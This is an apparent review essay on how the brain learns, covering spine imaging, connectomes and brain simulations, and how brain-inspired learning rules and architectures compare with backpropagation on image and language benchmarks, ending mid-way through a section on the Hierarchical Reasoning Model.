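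Microscopes can follow dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, for days or weeks, but they usually do not reveal where the input comes from. Sohn, Suzuki and colleagues (2022), in *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning*, imaged spines in the motor cortex as animals learned, and could identify the sending neurons only afterwards. They found that spines behaved differently depending on which of two circuits their input came from. Without separating the circuits, researchers would have mixed two patterns of change and might have fitted a rule that neither circuit follows.

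Imaging speed also limits these experiments. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, from July 2026, describes a method that records the shape of spines and their calcium signals over several days of learning. It takes one image per second, so five of O'Reilly's 200-millisecond cycles would pass between images. Francioni and colleagues took about 15 images per second at each depth, or three per cycle, but they imaged dendritic trunks rather than individual synapses. Calcium signals also rise and fade more slowly than the spikes that cause them. A team could therefore confirm that a synapse had strengthened over a week but be unable to tell whether it had responded to total activity, a change in activity, or a plateau.

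Researchers also cannot yet change synapses precisely enough to check what each one contributes. Jones and colleagues used simulation because rewiring the synapses on a real dendrite is "technologically infeasible". Experimenters mostly inhibit whole dendrites or classes of cells, as in the experiments on plateaus and error signals, and this always affects more than the process they are testing.

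Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing a task that animals learn quickly. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, published in March 2026, a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled how fast a reward moved within reach. Across 78 sessions with 10 mice, performance improved clearly within the first 40 trials, which typically took about seven minutes. An experimenter can record all of that learning in one session, without having to find the same cells again the next day. Sensors would still need to become faster and cover more identified synapses to catch the changes as they happened.

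## What do wiring diagrams and brain simulations reveal about learning?

Researchers map connectomes in dead tissue, where they can find every synapse and trace the two neurons it joins. They see each brain at only a single moment, so they cannot watch synapses change. A map can therefore help explain learning only if the wiring retains traces of how it formed.

### Making a connectome

Researchers first preserve the tissue with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals that make the cells visible under an electron microscope. Electron microscopes can resolve the thinnest axons, which ordinary light microscopes cannot. But axons lying just above or below would blur the picture, so researchers have to image the tissue in extremely thin layers. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Some teams cut the sample into sections about a thousandth as thick as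 a hair, collect them on tape and photograph each one. Others scan the top of an uncut block, shave off a layer and scan again, hundreds or thousands of times.

Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until researchers can tell neighbouring axons apart with a light microscope. The images are less detailed than those from an electron microscope, but researchers can add labels that mark particular molecules and so distinguish types of cell. Electron images don't show most of these molecules, including the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron responds.

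Software then has to work out which patches in successive images belong to the same cell, a step known as segmentation. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes flood-filling networks, which start at a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object. One false join may assign thousands of synapses to the wrong neuron, so people proofread the result. Proofreading FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Software is beginning to take over some of this work.

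Neuroscientists can summarise the finished map as a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if neuron $j$ is inhibitory.

### Maps so far, and their price

In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and others published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest complete wiring diagram yet. It includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Six years earlier, the record was half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. Because the nerve cord carries signals to and from the body, researchers can now trace a path from the fly's eyes to its legs.

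The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) published it in 2025. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the project, hoping to improve machine learning by reverse engineering the cortex's algorithms. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cube contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has fewer neurons than the male fly but about four times as many synapses. The cube is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and many of its axons come from cells outside it, so nobody can tell what signals they carried.

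| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Most complete map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 0.002 | whole nervous system, several animals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | whole brain, proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | whole brain, both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | about 1 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | about 1 mm³ |

Many laboratories are looking for a way to map a whole mouse brain. The images alone would take up about half an exabyte, or 500,000 terabytes. The price has fallen a long way, from about $16,000 per neuron for the roundworm in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 by 2030. This works out at a halving every three years or so. The same report uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one:

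| | Budget (US dollars) | Dollars per neuron | Dollars per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 billion | 14 | 2.3 million |
| Human | 100 billion | 1.16 | 80,000 |

A price of $1 per neuron would bring both projects within budget, but that price is harder to reach in mammals than in flies because mammal neurons have far more wiring. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but 10,000 times the volume, and microscopes have to image all of it. If cost scales with volume, a method that could map a mouse brain for $1 billion would have to become about 28 times cheaper to map a human brain for $100 billion. The mouse may cost less than $1 billion, since the report lists a first mouse connectome among projects that need $100 million or more.

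### Learned content or learning algorithm?

Byrnes doubts that better maps of the cortex would reveal much about its learning algorithm. He argues that the connections in an adult cortex are mostly the equivalent of a trained network's weights, so measuring them gives only indirect evidence about the procedure that produced them. Neuroscientists also already have a vast literature on cortical structure, so he expects further maps to add little. He has higher hopes for maps of the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks most of the circuits are innate.

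Research on flies partly supports him. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe the Dm3 neurons in the fly's visual system, whose axons had seemed randomly scattered. Sorting these cells by their connections revealed three subtypes, each running along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Researchers predicted from the wiring alone that the cells help to detect shapes, and recordings from living flies later confirmed it. A wiring map was enough to predict function here because the wiring hardly differs from fly to fly. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in the fly, whereas learning drives much of it in the mammalian cortex.

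A circuit that learns is a better test of Byrnes's argument. Krista Perks, Mariela Petkova and colleagues mapped one in the African elephantnose fish and published the result in *Nature* on 2 September 2026 as *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*. The fish finds prey by sensing electric fields, but its own electric pulses interfere with this sense. Part of its hindbrain learns to predict and cancel this interference, so that other signals stand out.

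Biologists already knew that some synapses in this circuit change quickly and others slowly, but not why it needs both. The map showed that cells with fast plasticity are always paired with cells with slow plasticity. As one of the lead researchers explains in Columbia's Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, fast cells learn quickly but are easily misled by random noise, and slow cells provide stability. A much simpler model than the team's shows the trade-off. Suppose that after each pulse a cell corrects its prediction $p$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of its latest error:

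$$p_{n+1} = p_n + \alpha\,(z_n - p_n)$$

Here $z_n$ is the interference from pulse $n$, which varies randomly around a steady value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only 3% of the initial error remains after five pulses, but the prediction keeps fluctuating 58% as much as the interference. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the fluctuation falls to 16%, but 77% of the initial error remains after five pulses. A circuit with both kinds of cell can adapt quickly and still settle on an accurate prediction.

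Januszewski and Jain, who also worked on the fish study, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The map supplied the architecture that joined the pieces of the team's computer model, but not the learning rules, and the model also relied on earlier electrical recordings. A study of the octopus also needed both kinds of evidence. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory structure with 22 million small neurons that each receive just one input. The wiring shows that each of these neurons has only one incoming connection to adjust, but a static image cannot show that the connection undergoes LTP, because that is a fact about its physiology.

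Researchers have also tried to infer the cortex's learning rule from its wiring. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 of its mouse's neurons while the animal watched videos, before cutting up the brain. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025), Zhuokun Ding and colleagues compared these recordings with the wiring map. They found that neurons that respond to similar visual features connect more often than the closeness of their axons and dendrites would predict.

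A Hebbian rule would produce this pattern, since neurons with similar responses often fire together. But Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task, and such networks normally learn by backpropagation. Some of the similarity could also have existed before the mouse saw anything. The finding is therefore consistent with almost every learning rule proposed for the cortex.

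A cleverer method compares pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same neuron. Both synapses in a pair have been exposed to the same spikes from the sender and receiver, so if a Hebbian rule set their strengths, they should have grown to a similar size. Alessandro Motta and colleagues used such pairs in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex* (2019) to put an upper limit on the share of connections that LTP could have pushed to their maximum strength. Their result is evidence about learning, even though it comes from a dead brain. The method cannot distinguish a Hebbian rule from O'Reilly's, because O'Reilly's rule also depends only on the activity of the two cells and would change both synapses alike. But it might help check Wright and colleagues' finding that apical and basal dendrites follow different rules. If they are right, two synapses between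 the same cells should be less similar in size when one is on an apical dendrite and the other on a basal one.

Byrnes's comparison with trained weights also understates what a connectome contains, because a connectome shows the architecture too. Several theories of cortical learning require specific architectural features that researchers could look for in a connectome. For example, standard predictive coding and the dendritic error model both need one-to-one connections between particular cells. If careful proofreading of several connected areas turned up no such pairs, both theories would be in doubt. Testing O'Reilly's theory would require a larger map, because the loop it depends on runs through the thalamus, which lies outside the MICrONS cube.

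Byrnes is right that a map of the cortex will not reveal its learning rule, but a map could eliminate some of the candidates. Cheap maps would be more useful for this than large ones. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that only a handful of connectomes exist even for the roundworm, too few to show how experience changes its wiring. At $1 per neuron, mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would cost about $120,000, and comparing ten trained mice with ten untrained ones would cost about $2.4 million. The true cost would probably be higher because mammalian neurons have more wiring. This comparison would show where training had changed the cortex, whereas a single map of a whole mouse brain would mix those changes with everything else the animal had learned.

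### Simulations with fixed synapses

A connectome seems to invite the next step, which is to run it on a computer. Mineault describes a simple way of doing this that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Their model treats each of the fly's neurons as a leaky container that fills with input and fires when it is full:

$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - v_{\text{rest}}) + k\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

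The voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ drifts back to its resting level at a rate set by $\tau$, while spikes $s_j$ from other neurons push it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron has the same settings, and the team tuned only $k$, which converts a synapse count into a connection strength. Models of this kind have correctly predicted parts of the circuits that flies use for feeding and grooming.

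Nothing in this equation changes $A_{ij}$ or $k$, so however often the simulated fly tastes sugar, its synapses stay as they were when the real fly died. A model like this can show what a circuit does with its existing connections, but it cannot test any account of how they got their strengths.

A programmer could add a learning rule in an afternoon by replacing each $kA_{ij}$ with a weight that changes over time according to one of the many formulas that theorists have proposed. Finding out whether the result is right would be harder. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to strength, as Kyllmann and Keesey stress, so the model would start from the wrong weights. A connectome also lacks synaptic delays and each neuron's electrical properties, and a modeller who can adjust all of these could probably make several different rules fit the same behaviour.

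Recordings of activity could narrow down the possibilities, but there are too few. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has individually recorded at least 95% of the neurons in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take one or two terabytes of memory, which is well within reach, so they see the shortage of data as a bigger obstacle than computing power. Fish Fire&Wire, a promising dataset available in a preliminary version, combines activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva. To test a learning rule, a team would have to record such an animal while it learned something, then check whether applying the rule to the earlier activity produced the later activity.

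#### Flies that play video games

The release of the male fly connectome prompted many amateur experiments. In early September 2026 the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced a simulated fly brain that was learning to play the shooting game Doom. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and Wormuth's program translates the resulting activity into moves. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. Other people connected simulations of the fly's brain to Super Mario 64, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music.

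These games don't show that anyone has a working copy of a brain that learns. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and concluded that most do not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the learning happens in an ordinary artificial network on top of the connectome, or the programmer trains the connectome itself with backpropagation. The dopamine in Wormuth's design could teach the fly only if the program also changed synapses in response, as three-factor rules do, and viewers can't tell from the video whether it does.

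Professional work can mislead in the same way. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the company said the fly had been "uploaded". The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the biologist Bing Brunton and her team replied two weeks later with a deliberately absurd experiment.

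Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a virtual fly body the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm's neurons, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked realistically. Since a worm's brain contains nothing about walking on six legs, the artificial network must have supplied the skill. Realistic behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a model's brain works like the animal's.

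A modeller can guard against this by swapping in different wiring to see whether the model gets worse. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, did so with the fly connectome. They kept the wiring fixed and trained only the connection strengths and the neurons' thresholds. The model told blue circles from yellow ones 92% of the time before any training. After training, it told circles from stars with 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

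Randomly rewired networks did better, at 70%. According to the abstract, the real connectome does better when total wiring length is the same, but one set of random networks with the same total length still outperformed it. The real connectome outperformed only the random networks that also had the fly's mix of short and long connections. This fits the idea that evolution found an efficient layout using mostly short connections. The result is limited evidence about learning, because the training didn't use the fly's own learning rule.

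John Tuthill, a co-author of the sphinx study, is fairly hopeful about simulation in the long run. But he told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models so far have made predictions about simple functions that neuroscientists already understood from recordings. A simulation would be more significant for AGI if it learned a new skill using a rule measured in living animals, and its synapses changed in the same places as the animals' did.

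### Models that predict brain activity

Some teams leave out the wiring and train artificial networks directly on recordings of brain activity. They are following the approach behind language models, hoping that predictions will keep improving as the data grow. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on this method, and that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models during the year.

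Stanford announced its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. It plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of scans of roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). That is around 140 hours per person, which is a very large amount for brain imaging. The investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

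Much of the data will come from functional MRI, which measures the flow and oxygen content of blood. This signal lags neural activity by seconds, and each point in a scan averages over a great many neurons. The other method, magnetoencephalography, can follow activity from one millisecond to the next but is worse at locating it. Neither can detect a change in a single synapse. The twin may become very good at predicting how an adult brain responds to a film or a sentence, which would make it a model of learned content. But it would be trained by ordinary machine learning, so its success would not show how the people in the scanner learned.

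Researchers disagree about whether such models explain anything. On 11 November 2026, Brunton and Mineault published a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue it in person four days later at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience.

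Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four-variable model of the neuron's spike is the classic example of a model that both predicts and explains. Its equations predict the shape of the spike and explain how it arises, with sodium rushing into the cell and then potassium flowing out more slowly. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but gives a biologist no explanation to reason with. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the same worry about models of the brain. Newton's laws are short enough that you can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair, but a model with a huge number of parameters may have no such summary.

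Jain and Lichtman answer that neuroscientists should change what they mean by understanding. They propose that a team understands a circuit if it can simulate the circuit's activity and predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection. They would also count generating artificial connectomes that nobody can distinguish from real ones. Predicting the effect of a cut connection is much harder than ordinary prediction, because the model has to be right about situations that were not in its data.

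*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, used a harder test to distinguish leading models of the visual cortex that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used each model to design images that should make particular neurons fire by precise amounts, then showed the images to monkeys. The models differed on this test, so several of them must have been partly wrong about how the cortex works, even though their earlier predictions were right.

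Copying the cortex's learning algorithm does not require an explanation as elegant as Hodgkin and Huxley's. But even Jain and Lichtman's tests mostly concern a circuit at one point in time. A model could pass them and still be unable to predict what the circuit will be like after a week of training. A more relevant test would give the model recordings from before an animal learns a task, along with everything the animal experiences, and check whether it predicts how each neuron's responses will change. A model that did this for tasks not in its training data would have captured part of the learning algorithm, even if nobody could yet write that algorithm down.

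### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Kyllmann and Keesey remark that nobody could reverse engineer a microprocessor without a wiring diagram. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already tried to do it with a wiring diagram. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, as if it were a brain. They had a complete wiring diagram of its roughly 3,500 transistors and a simulation in which they could record all of them at once. They treated running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours.

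They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting but didn't affect the others. Each of these transistors is part of some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that the game needed at a critical moment. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that the disabled part was dedicated to one behavior. They also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though these had no special role in producing the picture. The methods revealed plenty of structure, but none of it led to an engineer's explanation of the chip as a set of registers, adders and control circuits.

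Brains may be easier to understand than chips in some respects. A 1970s chip has almost no redundancy, so losing one transistor can crash the whole system, whereas a brain constantly loses neurons and keeps working. Neurons also come in many distinct types, which offer clues to what they do, while transistors are nearly all alike. Still, the study is a serious warning about what to expect from complete data, because Jonas and Kording had a perfect map and perfect recordings of a system far simpler than a fly's brain, and knew what the answer should look like.

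The chip also does not learn, so their study cannot show whether the same methods would recover a learning rule. Tests on artificial networks by Nayebi and colleagues are a better guide. They found that activity was more useful than weights for identifying the learning rule when the data were noisy or incomplete. Connectomes of the cortex are both, because synapse counts are a noisy measure of strength and the maps cover only a small part of the brain. Repeated recordings from a learning animal may therefore reveal more about the cortex's learning rule than a complete map of its synapses.

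## How well do brain-inspired methods perform in machine learning?

Engineers can test a proposed learning rule long before neuroscientists know whether the cortex uses it. They train one network with the rule and another with backpropagation on the same data, then compare the results. As of late 2026, the best of these rules nearly match backpropagation at classifying photographs in networks that are small by current standards, but nobody has used one to train a useful language model. Systems that borrow the brain's architecture but still train with backpropagation have gone further, and one of them caused a false alarm in 2025.

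### What brains still do better

Brains learn from less data than artificial networks, and they keep learning without losing what they already know. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. At about three quarters of an English word per token, the ratio is

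$$\frac{0.75\times 15\ \text{trillion}}{100\ \text{million}}\approx 110{,}000$$

At the child's rate, hearing that many words would take nearly 1.5 million years.

The ratio exaggerates the brain's advantage. Llama learned law, chemistry and several languages from its text, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. Children also learn from sight and touch. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that about $10^{14}$ bytes reach a child's brain through the optic nerves in the first four years, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. But children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can explain only part of the difference.

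BabyLM offers a fairer comparison because its entrants train on no more words than a child hears. After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, and the winners were transformers trained with backpropagation. So a network can learn much of a language's grammar from that amount of text without a new learning rule. Most of the remaining gap is in abilities such as following an argument or planning a journey, which no BabyLM entry can do as a 13-year-old can.

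Forgetting can occur even in a network with two weights and the output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose the network has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and its weights are (1, 0). It then has to learn to output 0 for the input (1, 1), for which it currently outputs 1. Backpropagation lowers both weights equally until the new output is correct, at (0.5, −0.5). The output for the old input has now fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the weights (1, −1) would have produced the correct output for both inputs. Large networks can lose whole skills this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

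Engineers can prevent this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones. In the small network, alternating between the two inputs leads to (1, −1). A company that has kept its training data can do the same with a language model, but it has to pay for the extra computation, and the model learns in occasional batches rather than throughout the day as a person does.

### Photographs

The standard ImageNet benchmark has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Until 2026, teams working on predictive coding and equilibrium propagation had used only smaller or shrunken versions of it. Their main difficulty was training deep networks. In predictive coding, the error fades as it travels back from the output, and *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) reports that performance degrades beyond roughly seven layers.

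*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) combined several corrections to predictive coding and matched backpropagation in a ten-layer network on smaller image datasets. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, describes training networks of more than 100 layers, though only on simple tasks.

In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier published the first result on full-sized ImageNet, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer predictive coding network by nudging its output slightly towards the right answer, then away from it, and comparing the two resulting states. It chose the right category for 66.2% of test photographs, against 67.7% for the same network trained with backpropagation. A brain would have trouble comparing two such states, but a simpler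 version that needs only one of them reached 65.3%.

The network's score is modest by current standards. The right category was missing from its top five guesses 13.2% of the time, slightly better than the 15.3% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom. But training the same ten-layer network with backpropagation only lowered the error to 12.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from the network's small size, not the learning rule.

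Feedback alignment has a more mixed record. Its direct version sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random weights. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaces those weights with small auxiliary networks that learn to predict the right answer, which makes the feedback depend on the layer's current activity. Weight Mirror, an older method, keeps layer-by-layer feedback but adjusts the feedback weights until they resemble the forward ones. Forward-Forward, proposed by Geoffrey Hinton in 2022, sends no errors between layers. Each layer learns by itself to respond strongly to correct examples and weakly to false ones.

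| Method | Network | ImageNet accuracy | With backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 10 layers | 66.2% | 67.7% | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Weight Mirror (2019) | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Same, with auxiliary networks | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
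| Direct feedback alignment | small vision transformer | 0.7% | 73.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| Same, with auxiliary networks | small vision transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| Forward-Forward, best variant | its own design | 26.2% | 76.2% (ResNet-50) | Al Mubasher and Awad |

The methods that most closely reproduce backpropagation's error signals do best. Weight Mirror almost matched backpropagation on ImageNet in 2019. Near-parity like this changes little by itself, because engineers already have backpropagation and gain no accuracy by switching.

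The scores for feedback alignment also overstate how well it works, because Lin and colleagues split each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset with 100 categories, they also tried 16 modules, so that almost every layer depended on the direct feedback. Accuracy fell to 50.5% with the auxiliary networks and 15.2% without them, while backpropagation reached 68.0%.

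Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, found the same pattern by varying how many layers errors could pass through in a 12-layer network trained with Forward-Forward. When every layer learned alone, the network classified 53% of test images correctly. Accuracy rose steadily as errors passed through blocks of two, three, four and six layers, and reached 79% with all twelve. Backpropagation reached 86%. If the cortex learns anything as hard as classifying photographs, it probably has some way to send errors across several layers.

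Small tests can hide these differences. Kerjan and colleagues found that all their variants performed about equally well on CIFAR-100, and that the better ones pulled ahead only on a shrunken ImageNet. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) found that an improved Forward-Forward method gained on backpropagation as the number of categories in artificial data rose, and with 50 categories it was two percentage points ahead of a closely matched network. On real images it instead fell further behind, from 2.4 points with 10 categories to 5.9 points with 100. Chen also tested the claim that Forward-Forward saves memory. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes, ordinary backpropagation with a standard memory-saving technique used about half as much memory as Forward-Forward and ran faster.

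### Language

Language is a more important test for AGI, but the evidence there is more limited. Researchers score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of five sizes on web text, using about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number, such as a weight). They compared backpropagation with Forward-Forward and with a less extreme local method, in which each layer learns to predict the next token on its own.

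| Parameters | Backpropagation | Layers that each predict the next token | Forward-Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward's perplexity was 3.7 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest, and it stopped improving after 51 million parameters. The milder method kept improving but also fell further behind backpropagation. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to deeper layers representing different inputs in increasingly similar ways. Backpropagation uses errors at the output to adjust earlier layers so that they represent two inputs differently when those inputs need different answers, but a layer that learns alone doesn't receive that information.

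Predictive coding carries errors between layers, and in November 2026 Salvatori and Forasassi used it to train a small transformer. To avoid the problem of depth, they joined a short stack of layers into a loop. Activity can pass round the loop many times, so the network performs a long computation while errors cross only a few layers. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 110.8, compared with 112.6 when they trained the same looped network with exact gradients (lower is better).

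This is an advance for predictive coding, but the model was not compared with a standard transformer and had only 8.7 million parameters. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had about 170 times as many. Training also took a lot of computation for a model of that size, since each update on the Wikipedia text needed 400 rounds of calculation just to work out how the activity should shift.

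The training text contained 48 million tokens, comparable to what a child hears in the first few years. If predictive coding were the reason children learn from so little, it should have performed much better than backpropagation, but the two performed about equally well. This is expected of a method that approximates backpropagation's updates, and it fits the idea that the brain's efficiency with data comes from something other than its learning rule. One small experiment cannot settle this, especially as the network received only text, without the other sensory input a child gets.

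### Spiking networks and Axon

Spiking networks have reached much larger sizes, but with backpropagation. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a spiking neuron's output has no useful slope for backpropagation to follow. Programmers work around this with a surrogate gradient, calculating the errors as if the output changed smoothly. Al Mubasher and Awad list a spiking transformer with 65 million parameters that was trained this way and reached 85.7% on ImageNet, well above anything in the earlier table.

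In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer from Alibaba, changed the architecture, and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. The models performed roughly as well as comparable open transformers. Most of their learning happened during Qwen's original training, so they are evidence that a language model can run efficiently on spikes, but little evidence about how a spiking brain could learn language.

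Axon, O'Reilly's simulation software, is closer to the biology and combines spiking neurons with O'Reilly's own learning rule. O'Reilly states that Axon has learned "a wide range of challenging cognitively motivated tasks", and its website lets visitors run many of the models in a browser. But the 2026 paper gives no scores on ImageNet, language or any other standard test. This is a gap in O'Reilly's argument, because O'Reilly asks in the paper whether implementations of a learning mechanism have shown the capacity for human-level intelligence. Backpropagation's record does not show that a noisy approximation of it built from spiking neurons would do as well at scale.

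### Borrowing the architecture

Monty is the most radical of the systems that copy the brain's organisation, and it uses no backpropagation. It comes from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta. Each of its learning modules is modelled on a small column of cortex. As a sensor moves over an object, the module records what the sensor detects at each location, using coordinates fixed to the object. Several modules can vote on what the object is.

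*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned to recognise the objects and their orientation with far less training than a vision transformer. It also largely avoids forgetting, because it stores each new object as a separate model and leaves the old models unchanged. However, separate models share little. A network that stores everything in the same weights can apply what it learned about cups to jugs, and much of a language model's ability seems to come from this kind of sharing. Nobody has yet shown that Monty's approach extends from objects to language or abstract reasoning.

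Other recent designs start from language models and add memory that changes as the model reads. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) introduced Hope, a model whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts pick up new information while the slow ones protect old knowledge, much as the hippocampus and cortex are thought to divide the work. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer of the same size.

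*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the start-up Pathway, 2025) describes a network whose connections strengthen by a Hebbian rule while it reads. The network performed as well as GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The underlying weights of both models were trained by backpropagation, so the Hebbian changes supplement that method. The paper doesn't show that the network can, like a person, keep learning new skills for months without losing old ones.

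### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a false alarm

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore start-up, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has two connected networks, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for details, and its makers compared this with how brain regions work at different speeds. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

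HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model. HRM had only 27 million parameters and had trained on about 1,000 puzzles, with no general pretraining. To some readers, it looked like the start of a new kind of AI that learned as efficiently as a brain. One AI safety writer gave a roughly 75% chance that a model from this line of research would match GPT-4's language ability by February 2026 with at most a tenth of its parameters. Bettors on a prediction market about a similar question put the chance at around 10%.

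Sceptics had good reasons to doubt HRM before any outside test. It could only solve puzzles, and narrow systems are often small. AlphaZero, which plays Go better than any person, has roughly as many parameters. HRM had also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on their answers. The rules allowed this, but it meant that HRM had not learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles without first training on their examples. For each test puzzle, it also solved up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions and submitted the two most common answers. Another small system reached 20% by training only on the puzzle it was trying to solve.

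ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published its own analysis in August 2025. On puzzles that HRM's makers had never seen, the model scored 32%, which is still impressive for its size. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. The analysts then changed one part at a time to find out what was producing the score:

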